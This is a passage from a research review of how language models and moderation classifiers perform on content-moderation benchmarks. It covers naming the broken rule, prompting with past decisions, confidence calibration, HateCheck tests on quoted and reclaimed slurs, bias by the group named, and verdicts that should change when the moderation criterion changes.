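The four guard models in the same study had false positive rates of 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the chat models, or about 23% without Llama. The guard models' miss rates varied more. WildGuard missed 11% of harmful texts, but its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks. ShieldGemma, whose built-in policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50%.

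### Naming the broken rule

A moderator who removes a post usually has to say which rule it broke. The other two datasets in Mazzoni and Failla's study test whether a model can identify the rule. The first is *PluRule*, which Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built from Reddit. It pairs a comment that broke a community's rule with a comment from the same discussion that did not. The second is HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled with 41 separate policies from Facebook's rules on hate speech. For each text, the model chooses one rule or "No rules broken".

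The table gives the results in per cent. Mazzoni and Failla shortened Jev's requests so that Laya could receive the same ones. They did not publish detection rates for the *PluRule* test set. The two HateModerate figures for harmless texts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test and model | Information in the request | Violations detected | Violations with the right rule named | Harmless texts let through | All verdicts exactly right |
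|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest Reddit communities, Jev | rules | 60.4 | 37.1 | 68.3 | 52.7 |
| Six largest Reddit communities, Jev | rules and past decisions | 74.4 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| *PluRule* test set, Jev | rules | | 35.3 | 61.4 | 48.4 |
| *PluRule* test set, Jev | rules and past decisions | | 43.9 | 63.2 | 53.6 |
| *PluRule* test set, GPT-5.2 | rules | | 40.9 | 69.2 | 55.0 |
| HateModerate, Jev | rules | 98.2 | 27.6 | 32 | 29.4 |
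| HateModerate, Jev | rules and past decisions | 96.5 | 54.3 | 48 | 51.6 |

A model that names the right rule has also detected the violation, so its naming score cannot exceed its detection score, but the size of the gap matters. In the six Reddit communities, given only the rules, Jev named the right rule for 61% of the violations it detected. On HateModerate the share was 28%. Laya's results show that a detection score alone can be misleading. Given only Facebook's policies, Laya flagged every sentence, violating or harmless, and named the right policy for 10% of the violations.

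The gap has several likely causes. A slur or an insult can show that a text breaks some rule without showing which hate-speech policy it breaks. Policies also overlap. Mazzoni and Failla removed 175 HateModerate sentences that annotators had assigned to more than one policy, but some of the remaining sentences probably fit a second policy that nobody recorded, and a model that picks that policy is marked wrong.

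Many Reddit rules have little to do with harm. A comment can break a rule because it repeats an earlier comment, lacks a required tag or appears on the wrong day, and its wording may not show this. On the *PluRule* test set, always answering "No rules broken" would be right half the time. In the published results, GPT-5.2 with the surrounding discussion was right 69% of the time in pairs about civility, 63% in those about self-promotion, 44% in those about reposts and 30% in those about location rules. Jev's scores put the types of rule in nearly the same order. Kachwala and colleagues call this kind of moderation a fundamental challenge for language models.

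Training on past decisions helps here. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues on 15 Reddit communities, in which fine-tuned models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were on average 11.5 points more accurate than larger models that were not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o. In *Asking for It* (2026), Samory, Pamfile and colleagues trained small question-answering models to identify which rule had been broken on Reddit and Lemmy, another network of self-governed communities. These models beat earlier systems and worked for communities and rules that were not in their training data.

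### Written rules against past decisions

Past decisions can also go into the prompt as examples. For each new text, Mazzoni and Failla's software found the five most similar texts that moderators or annotators had already judged, and added them with their verdicts. The prompt still included the complete list of rules, so the past decisions were the only difference. Jev's share of exactly right verdicts rose by 12 points in the six large communities, by 5 on the *PluRule* test set and by 22 on HateModerate. Laya's share changed by −1, +1 and +9 points, respectively. In the six communities, the pool of past decisions included other comments from the test data, but Jev made similar gains when the examples came only from separate training data.

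Written rules added almost nothing when Jev already had the past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla limited the options to "No rules broken" and the rules that appeared among the five similar cases, then compared requests with and without the text of those rules. Adding the text lowered Jev's share of exactly right verdicts from 72.5% to 71.1% in the large communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the *PluRule* test set and from 50.9% to 50.8% on HateModerate. In another HateModerate test, they removed the policy texts and replaced the policy names with arbitrary codes. Jev did slightly better with the codes than with the real names, at 52.5%.

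With arbitrary codes, Jev had no rule to apply. It could only give a sentence the same code as the similar sentences in the request. This is useful for reproducing past decisions, but it means Jev agrees with the labels without following a stated criterion. It would also cause problems after a policy change, because the stored decisions would still follow the old rule. Mazzoni and Failla add that past decisions can carry over the inconsistencies and biases of the people who made them.

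Past decisions may also show which rules moderators enforce. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev no past decisions but removed from the list every rule without a recorded violation, its score in the six communities rose from 52.7% to 59.3%, about half the gain from adding past decisions to the full list. However, a shorter list can leave out the rule that a comment broke. This happened often on the *PluRule* test set when Jev could choose only from the rules in the five similar cases. Jev was right more often overall because it let more comments through, but it named the broken rule for just 26.5% of violations.

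Past decisions gave Jev smaller gains on the simpler question of whether a text is harmful. When it returned a probability that the text was harmful, its AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.816 on OLID, from 0.749 to 0.755 on HateXplain and from 0.902 to 0.940 on ModerationBench. Laya improved on ModerationBench but got much worse on the other two. With past decisions, it flagged 97% of HateXplain posts, and its AUROC there fell to 0.515, barely better than guessing.

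### Sending uncertain verdicts to a person

If a model's confidence indicates which verdicts are likely to be wrong, a platform can send only those to human moderators and automate the rest. Confidence can be unreliable because it is too high overall or because it is no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

Hu measured the first problem with expected calibration error. This sorts the verdicts into ten bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and averages the differences. With $n_b$ verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ in total:

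$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The six chat models were 94% confident on average but right only 74% of the time. Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of every verdict by one constant $T$, which the user fits on labelled examples. With a $T$ of 6, for example, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.68. The fitted constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

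Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict or the order of the verdicts by confidence, so a reviewer who checks the least confident half receives the same texts as before. Whether that review helps depends only on that order. The table shows Hu's error rates, in per cent, for the verdicts that remain automated.

| Chat model | All verdicts | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
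| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 |

Human review helped every model, but it helped least where it was badly needed. OLMo had one of the two lowest calibration errors, yet a quarter of its most confident verdicts were wrong. Llama was still wrong on a third of the texts even with people doing half the work. These small open models are well behind the best available in 2026, so the error rates themselves probably do not apply to current systems.

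Hu compared two measures of a model's confidence, the probability of the answer token and the model's own rating on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating was closer to the true accuracy for all six models, but the token probability was better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. Token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini, so their users have to rely on the rating, which ranks verdicts less well.

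Mazzoni and Failla checked what would happen if a platform automated only the verdicts that Jev gave a confidence score of at least 0.8. All figures are percentages from requests that included past decisions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all verdicts | Share with confidence of at least 0.8 | Accuracy of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest Reddit communities | 65.1 | 45.0 | 79.5 |
| *PluRule* test set | 53.6 | 41.0 | 67.6 |
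| HateModerate | 51.0 | 35.5 | 75.8 |
| OLID | 73.5 | 54.6 | 85.5 |
| HateXplain | 66.1 | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| ModerationBench | 86.7 | 71.9 | 94.3 |

High confidence was a useful signal on every dataset, but the accuracy of high-confidence verdicts varied widely. With two options, a confidence score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.9, so verdicts scoring above 0.8 would be right at least 90% of the time if the scores were well calibrated. These verdicts reached that accuracy on ModerationBench, but only three quarters of them were right on HateXplain.

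On 1,000 ModerationBench posts, Jev would make about 133 errors. Human moderators would review 281 of the posts, including 92 of the errors, and the other 41 errors would remain. On the same number of HateXplain posts, they would have to review more than half, and about 120 errors would still get through. Laya's confidence was of little use. On ModerationBench, its confident verdicts were slightly less accurate than its verdicts overall.

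Nobody can tell from the confidence scores alone which of these situations applies to a new platform. A team that wants to automate the confident verdicts first has to check a sample of them against human labels, and repeat the check when the model or the content changes.

### Rare violations, pooled categories and missing conversations

Most of these benchmarks contain a far higher share of violations than a real platform does, which inflates precision, as the base-rate example in the first section showed. To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues collected new Reddit comments for five weeks in late 2023 and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed, an average of 2%. On these comments, GPT-3.5's precision was 6.2%, compared with 83% on the balanced sample, and its recall fell from 43% to 29%.

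The lower base rate accounts for most of the fall in precision. The averages imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 9% of retained comments in both settings, but retained comments were now 49 times as common as removed ones. The true precision was probably higher than 6.2%, because moderators miss some violations. In an earlier study of a moderation tool called Crossmod, moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that the tool had flagged but nobody had removed.

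Even the very low false-positive rates in Waibl and colleagues' study leave some doubt about live use. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of about 1% could still make zero errors on 300 harmless requests. At that rate, if 1% of real requests were harmful, about half of the flags would be wrong.

Hu takes base rates into account with a cost formula, in which $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false positive:

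$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FP} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

Here $\text{FP}$ is the false-positive rate and $\text{Miss}$ the share of harmful texts missed. Of the chat models Hu ranks this way, OLMo has the lowest weighted error when 1% of texts are harmful, because it flags so little. Its weighted error is 0.10 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.15 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive. A program that flagged nothing would have weighted errors of 0.01 and 0.10, so on these assumptions a platform would do better without the model.

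An overall score can also hide poor detection of one type of harm. Among posts on which all the human judges agreed, Chou and colleagues' models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones but a markedly smaller share of intolerant posts and threats. OLMo missed 16% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 94% of the harmful material in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers covering 14 types of harm.

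Many benchmark texts also appear without the conversation around them. Kumar and colleagues took 4,131 replies that GPT-3.5 had misjudged and added the comment that each one answered. This corrected 35% of the errors, including 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. They reran only the misjudged replies, so the test doesn't show how many correct verdicts the added context would have made wrong. On the *PluRule* test set, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with the comment alone and 57.7% with its best selection of context, which could include the discussion, the original post, the user and images. Missing context therefore explains only a small part of GPT-5.2's poor performance there.

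## Constructed test cases: which texts are misjudged

To find out which kinds of text a model misjudges, researchers write or select texts that differ in one feature, such as a negation, a quotation or the group mentioned. They then check whether the model's verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

The best-known collection of this kind is *HateCheck*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate about what moderation systems get wrong. From the answers and earlier research, they built 29 tests with 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, and eleven cover harmless texts that look similar. "I hate immigrants" is in one of the hateful tests, and its partner "I love immigrants" is in one of the harmless ones. A model that flags both has probably reacted to the word "immigrants".

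HateCheck counts a text as hateful only if it attacks a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. The table shows how often the Perspective API, the commercial classifier described in the previous section, classified texts correctly in December 2020.

| Kind of text | Example | Correct verdict | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | hateful | 98.6% |
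| Implied contempt | "[group] belong in a zoo." | hateful | 85.0% |
| Praise for a group | "I love [group]." | not hateful | 54.0% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | not hateful | 3.8% |
| Hate quoted and condemned | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 15.6% |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | not hateful | 84.6% |

Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was about 69%. Current models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

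In the remaining errors, a model may have misread the text, or it may have read the text correctly but applied a different rule from the annotators because the policy leaves the case open. Editing the policy can fix the second kind of error but may not help with the first.

Most of the errors that Wang and Song's four models shared look like the second kind. All four misjudged the same 26 texts, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such cases. Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." The main prompt did not include HateCheck's definition, and in everyday speech many people would call that sentence hateful. Including the definition may not prevent such errors, though. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, gave GPT-3.5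 a nearly identical definition, and it still often flagged abuse of individuals as hate speech.

### Quoting hate to condemn it

People who argue against hate speech often quote it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and a classifier that doesn't separate the two will remove posts in which people object to abuse.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on hateful statements and on expert-written replies opposing them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% (±5 points) of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the statements.

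GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hatred of Jews but 1.2% of replies to hatred of women. It also seemed to make more errors on replies with quotation marks, but the published percentages correspond to errors on 2 of 7 replies with quotation marks and 6 of 83 without, which is too few to be sure. A parallel test on replies to misinformation showed the same pattern: the error rate was 25.0% with quotation marks and 9.8% without.

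This may partly explain why error rates have been much higher on HateCheck, which quotes hate word for word. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found that Llama 3 8B misjudged 93.75% of the texts that quote hate in order to condemn it. In Wang and Song's study, MiniMax misjudged 27 of 173 such texts. Perspective had earlier misjudged 146 of them.

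*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a related test in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi in Latin script. The test has 72 generated pairs in which one sentence applies a slur to a woman and the other repeats the slur while condemning that use. A pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are right, so a model that flags every slur is 50% accurate but scores zero on pairs. The best of five simple trained classifiers was 93% accurate and got 82% of the pairs right. It recognised all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 insults, the opposite of the usual error. A frontier language model classified every sentence correctly, but Yadav and Bhardwaj call it an "author-model ceiling", so its score is better read as an upper limit than as an independent result.

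Pair scores can look more informative than they are. On the published pairs that Wang and Song examined, the share of pairs with both verdicts correct was within 0.8 points of the share expected from the accuracy on each half if errors were independent.

Only some of these models seem to misread the quotation. Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately whether each reply used or mentioned the harmful language, and it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread and 4.5% of the others, so misreading explains a good part of the problem. MiniMax's explanations describe the text as quoting someone but still treat the derogatory phrase as objectionable. This looks like a stricter rule rather than a misunderstanding, although a model's explanation is not a reliable record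 of how it reached its verdict. Some platforms might want that rule, but one that doesn't should say in its policy that people may quote hate to condemn it.

Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 in the prompt how using hateful language differs from mentioning it, stated that a mention does not make a text hateful, added examples and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The explanation alone reduced the share of wrongly flagged replies to 5.4%, and examples alone reduced it to 5.0%.

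### Slurs reclaimed by the group they target

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that targets them, using it among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 social media posts to test how models handle reclaimed slurs. There were 100 posts each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, and at least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory use.

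Chance and Chang compared each of four moderation models with a related general-purpose model: LlamaGuard 3 with Llama 3.1 8B, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, WildGuard with WildLlama, and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation with GPT-4o. Neither type was consistently better. Agreement with the annotators' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On the n-word, Llama had a kappa of 0.04 and every other system was at zero or below. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with a longer prompt that defined the two categories.

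WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. This would be a serious failure on a social network, but WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and it cannot label a use as reclaimed. Chance and Chang counted any flag from WildGuard or LlamaGuard as "derogatory".

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the general-purpose models. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the short prompt omitted this instruction. The longer prompt included it along with the definitions. Some of the low agreement under the short prompt may therefore come from asking the models a different question from the one the annotators answered.

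The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but lowered it for Llama and WildLlama. Because it added two things at once, the gains cannot be attributed to the definitions alone. ShieldGemma takes a policy instead of a task prompt, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which they report as the largest gain in the study. The statement mostly made ShieldGemma less likely to flag any use, whether reclaimed or derogatory. Its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and for the n-word the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). Such a change lets through more reclaimed posts but also more real abuse.

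The models' policies explain some of these errors. ShieldGemma's standard policy prohibits racial slurs by name and does not mention reclamation, so it is unclear whether reclaimed slurs are allowed. LlamaGuard's policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. A friendly greeting between members of a group does neither, yet LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

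In other cases the text lacks the information needed to classify it. The same sentence can be affectionate from one author and abusive from another, and the model cannot learn from a definition who wrote it. A platform would have to supply that context or, as Chance and Chang suggest, send such posts to human reviewers.

Models handled reclaimed uses of the b-word best, as Perspective had in 2020. On HateCheck's reclaimed slurs, Perspective got 11 of 15 texts with the b-word right and none of the 51 with the n-word or the f-word. Chance and Chang point out that the errors fall most heavily on Black users, and that reclaimed use of the b-word is widespread among dominant groups. They cannot establish from their data whether this wider use causes the gap in accuracy.

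### The group named, and dialect

Many HateCheck texts come from templates with a slot for the name of a group. Researchers can fill the slot with any of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants), and the correct verdict stays the same.

Wang and Song used 421 such templates, 325 of them hateful. For each group $g$ they measured how much more often a model misjudged sentences about that group than the same sentences about the other six. With $e_{tg}$ equal to 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $|T|$ for the number of templates:

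$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\Bigl(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Bigr)$$

A hateful template adds 1 to the sum for women if the model misses it only when it targets women. A template that the model misses for every group adds 0, so sentences that are hard whichever group they target do not count as bias.

Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, and MiniMax missed only two hateful sentences about women. In 2020, Röttger and colleagues found a much larger gap in one of their fine-tuned BERT models, which misclassified sentences about women roughly twice as often as sentences about other groups.

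The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" as strong aversion to a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women but caught for at least one other group.

One could defend some of these verdicts. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against "that woman" is less clearly hatred of a group. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women as a group.

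Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women narrowed from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. This is evidence against an unclear policy being the main cause. The definition had a clear effect on sentences about immigrants, because it lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of its explanations mentioned this omission. Adding a word to the policy would easily fix that error.

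Harmless sentences that merely name a group used to cause many false positives. In 2020, the worse of the two BERT models recognised only 20.6% of neutral statements such as "We are a group of [group]" as harmless. The problem is much smaller in the four models Wang and Song tested. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of the 13 errors on texts about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

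Swapping the group named in a text does not test dialect, because the rest of the wording stays the same. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, treats it as a separate type of error when a service misclassifies a dialect such as African American English as hate speech. A matched test would have to express the same meaning in two dialects, and keeping everything else equal is much harder when most of the words change.

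### Hostility without offensive words

HateCheck includes sentences that express hatred indirectly, without a slur or swear word, such as "I'd rather die than date [group]". In 2020, Perspective's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on these sentences than on open hatred, and the accuracy of the two BERT models was 17 and 29 points lower.

More recent models have the same weakness to very different degrees. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages. In one of these languages, OpenAI's o3 recognised 98% of openly dehumanising statements and 88% of implied insults, compared with 94% and 84% for Gemini and 79% and 38% for DeepSeek.

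A model may detect an implied insult but not flag it if the policy doesn't mention implied hostility. To test this, Melis and colleagues added a sentence to their definition explaining that hate speech can be indirect and can rely on irony or stereotypes. On HateCheck, this raised Mistral 7B's macro-F1 from 76.9 to 80.7 but lowered Llama 3's from 79.7 to 77.4. On real social media posts, Mistral's score rose by 0.3 points and Llama's fell by 1.6.

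They also tried an exceptions clause, which stated that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech even if they are offensive. Mistral misjudged 34.8% of the harmless texts that resemble hate when it was given no definition, and 23.3% when it was given a definition with the exceptions clause. However, its error rate on two categories of harder hateful texts, one of them disguised spelling, rose from about 20% to 29%. Anyone who adds a clause to correct one type of error therefore has to retest the others. All of these models are small, and a larger one may handle such clauses better.

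### Emoji and languages other than English

Das and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on HateCheck in English and on *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a version in ten other languages. They reported macro-F1 scores of 89.2 for English, 71.6 for Arabic and 67.3 for Hindi.

These figures are hard to interpret. For English, the reported F1 is 99.7 on hateful texts and 78.6 on harmless ones. Under the usual definition, a score of 99.7 allows only about 15 errors in the whole collection, far too few to lower the other score to 78.6. Das and colleagues may have scored the hateful and harmless texts separately. If so, GPT-3.5 judged about 65% of the harmless texts correctly in English, 33% in Arabic and 24% in Hindi, while recognising nearly all of the hateful ones.

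The accuracies on individual tests don't depend on this calculation, and they also show heavy over-flagging. GPT-3.5 classified only 1.4% of one type of counterspeech correctly in Arabic, and 4.1% of another type in Hindi. It scored below 50% on abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions, in most languages other than English. The prompt included the definition every time, so an unclear policy cannot explain why the model did worse in one language than in another. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models handle Hindi or Arabic.

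Translation also changes what a test can cover. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent, so a good score in those languages does not show how a model handles reclaimed slurs.

Das and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 3,930 texts in which emoji replace a verb, a group's name or parts of a word, or in which a cheerful emoji accompanies a hateful sentence. The model had the most trouble with hateful sentences that contained positive emoji. It probably misread these sentences, because no ordinary policy treats a threat as harmless when a smiling face is added.

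### Film reviews edited to reverse the opinion

The same method works for sentiment. Wang, Xie and colleagues selected existing sentences for their negation test, but researchers can also edit a text so that its correct label changes. Wang and Song tested their four models on 2,438 pairs of film reviews from an older collection. Crowd workers had created each pair by editing a review as little as possible to make a positive one negative or a negative one positive.

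The four models' balanced accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 94.8%. They did worst on reviews that workers had edited from negative to positive, where accuracy was 78% to 90%, compared with 94% to 98% on the others. All four models misjudged the same 170 texts, 83 of them from this group. The models' explanations cited leftover criticism or sarcasm.

The models may be right about some of the texts they are marked as misjudging. Suppose an editor changes "a dreadful film" to "a delightful film" but leaves in "I checked my watch every ten minutes." The label is now "positive", but a careful reader might call the review mixed or take the praise as sarcastic. The remedy is to have new readers label the edited text or to offer "mixed" as a category, since a better model would not fix such an error.

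These pairs do not measure sarcasm or mixed feelings separately, and they do not test whether the name of a person, country or company affects the verdict. Testing for the effect of a name would require sentences that are identical except for the name. If a model labels "Profits at [company] fell by a tenth" negative for one company and neutral for another, the company's name is affecting the verdict.

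### How often such texts occur

Constructed tests measure how often a model misjudges a type of text, but not how common that type is on a platform. MiniMax wrongly flagged 15.6% of the HateCheck posts that quote hate and condemn it. At that rate, a platform with a million posts a day would wrongly flag about 16 of them if 100 were of this kind, and about 1,560 if 10,000 were. Yadav and Bhardwaj warn that their scores measure specific skills, not performance in use.

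The error rate may also differ on real posts. Röttger and colleagues' texts average about nine words and have no accompanying conversation or images. The researchers started with 59 candidate tests and dropped those without a clear right answer, such as tests of humour, so the most disputed posts are missing. They also point out that a good score shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it is generally capable.

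High scores on HateCheck have become less informative because its texts have been public for years, and Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was trained on them. To find out how much harm these errors do on its own platform, a team has to draw a random sample of live posts, have people label them, and count the posts of each type.

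## Same text, different rule: whether the verdict changes when it should

HateCheck pairs each text with one definition of hate speech and one correct verdict, so a good score does not show that a model would change its verdict if the rule changed.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four language models the same texts under different criteria. They tested whether a model's verdicts on a text differed when two criteria required different verdicts and agreed when both required the same one, which they call criterion-conditioned behaviour. All four models often failed, especially when they had to tell harmful intent from usable instructions.

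### Three criteria and six scores

Moderation rules usually mix several kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues wrote three criteria that each cover only one:

- Offensive wording: flag a text if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Allow mild or incidental ones.
- Harmful intent: flag a text if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or pressures others into it.
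- Usable instructions: flag a text if it gives practical guidance, or detail specific enough to imitate. Allow a text that only asks for instructions, or that reports or condemns the act.

"I want to hurt him" violates the intent criterion but contains no instructions. A dry, step-by-step explanation of how to commit fraud contains instructions, though its author may not endorse fraud.

No existing benchmark had separate labels for these criteria, and paying people to label tens of thousands of texts three times would have been expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead used a method called DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of COntent). GPT-4.1, which was not one of the four models under test, gave each text six scores from 0 to 10. It was not given the three criteria, so it could not choose scores to fit a verdict.

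| Symbol | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| $w$ | how much sensitive or offensive wording the text contains |
| $h$ | how far the text is about harm |
| $s$ | how strongly the author supports or urges what the text describes |
| $p$ | how far the text consists of steps, methods or instructions |
| $v$ | how concrete and vivid the description is |
| $d$ | how far the author questions, rejects or neutrally reports what the text describes |

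Fixed functions then turned the scores into labels. A text counts as breaking a criterion if its scores meet these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{offensive wording:}\quad & w > 2\\
\text{harmful intent:}\quad & h > 3,\ \ s > 3\ \text{ and }\ s - d > 2\\
\text{usable instructions:}\quad & h > 3\ \text{ and }\ (p > 4\ \text{ or }\ v > 4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to kill someone and get away with it, and GPT-4.1 scores the message $w=4$, $h=9$, $s=5$, $p=0$, $v=1$ and $d=0$. The message breaks the wording criterion because $w$ is above 2, and the intent criterion because the support score $s$ is above 3 and exceeds the distance score $d$ by 5. It does not break the instructions criterion, because $p$ and $v$ are both low.

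Zhang and colleagues labelled texts from four moderation benchmarks in this way, including 20,000 online comments from Civil Comments and 5,000 messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each request contained the text and one criterion in ordinary words, but not the scores.

### How a model can ignore the criterion and still score well

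Measuring accuracy on each criterion separately can miss a model's complete failure to distinguish between the criteria. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a three-text toy case. In the invented example below, which has the same structure, the model flags every text, whatever the criterion.

| Text | Correct verdict on intent | Correct verdict on instructions | Model's verdict both times | Both right? |
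|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges readers to cheat their insurer and explains how | flag | flag | flag | yes |
| Urges readers to cheat their insurer but gives no method | flag | allow | flag | no |
| Explains neutrally how people cheat insurers, step by step | allow | flag | flag | no |

The model is right on two of the three texts under the intent criterion and on two of the three under the instructions criterion. But it gets both verdicts right on only one text, where both criteria give the same verdict, so its two-thirds accuracy overstates how well it applies each criterion.

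Zhang and colleagues therefore compute pair accuracy, the share of texts on which a model gets both verdicts right. They report it separately for texts whose two labels agree and texts whose labels conflict. The model in the example scores 100% on the agreeing text and 0% on the conflicting ones. Any model that ignores the criterion scores 0% on texts with conflicting labels, because its two verdicts never differ. A program that flipped a coin for each verdict would score about 25%.

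### Intent and instructions on ToxicChat

The contrast is largest on ToxicChat. The pooled columns in the table compare the models' verdicts with the benchmark's original labels, which combine all types of toxicity. The last two columns give pair accuracy for intent and instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pooled accuracy | Pooled F1 | Accuracy, wording | Accuracy, intent | Accuracy, instructions | Both right, labels agree | Both right, labels conflict |
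|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 71 | 82 | 55 | 63 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 81 | 90 | 69 | 63 | 59 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 62 | 64 | 68 | 64 | 43 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94 | 65 | 86 | 62 | 63 | 56 | 15 |

The pooled accuracies of 90% to 94% are less impressive than they look, because most ToxicChat messages are harmless. The published scores imply that roughly 6% to 21% are toxic, depending on which model's scores one uses. The pooled F1 scores, from 62 to 81, are a better guide.

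The pooled scores don't show how badly the models do when intent and instructions require different verdicts. They got both right in only 6% to 17% of these cases. Random guessing would get 25%, so their errors are not random. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often gave the same verdict under both criteria. The models did better on the other three benchmarks, getting 22% to 53% of the conflicting cases right, but only GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's moderation dataset got more than half.

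The criterion had some effect on the models' verdicts. When offensive wording and usable instructions required different verdicts, GPT-5.2 got both right in 58% of cases on ToxicChat and in 80% to 86% on the other benchmarks. Some of this success may come from a general tendency rather than careful reading of each text. A model that flags readily for wording and hardly ever for instructions will get most of these conflicts right, but it will also flag the wording of harmless texts. Gemini's results on Civil Comments fit this pattern, with 81% of the conflicting cases right but only 40% of the cases where both labels matched.

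### Which way the models err

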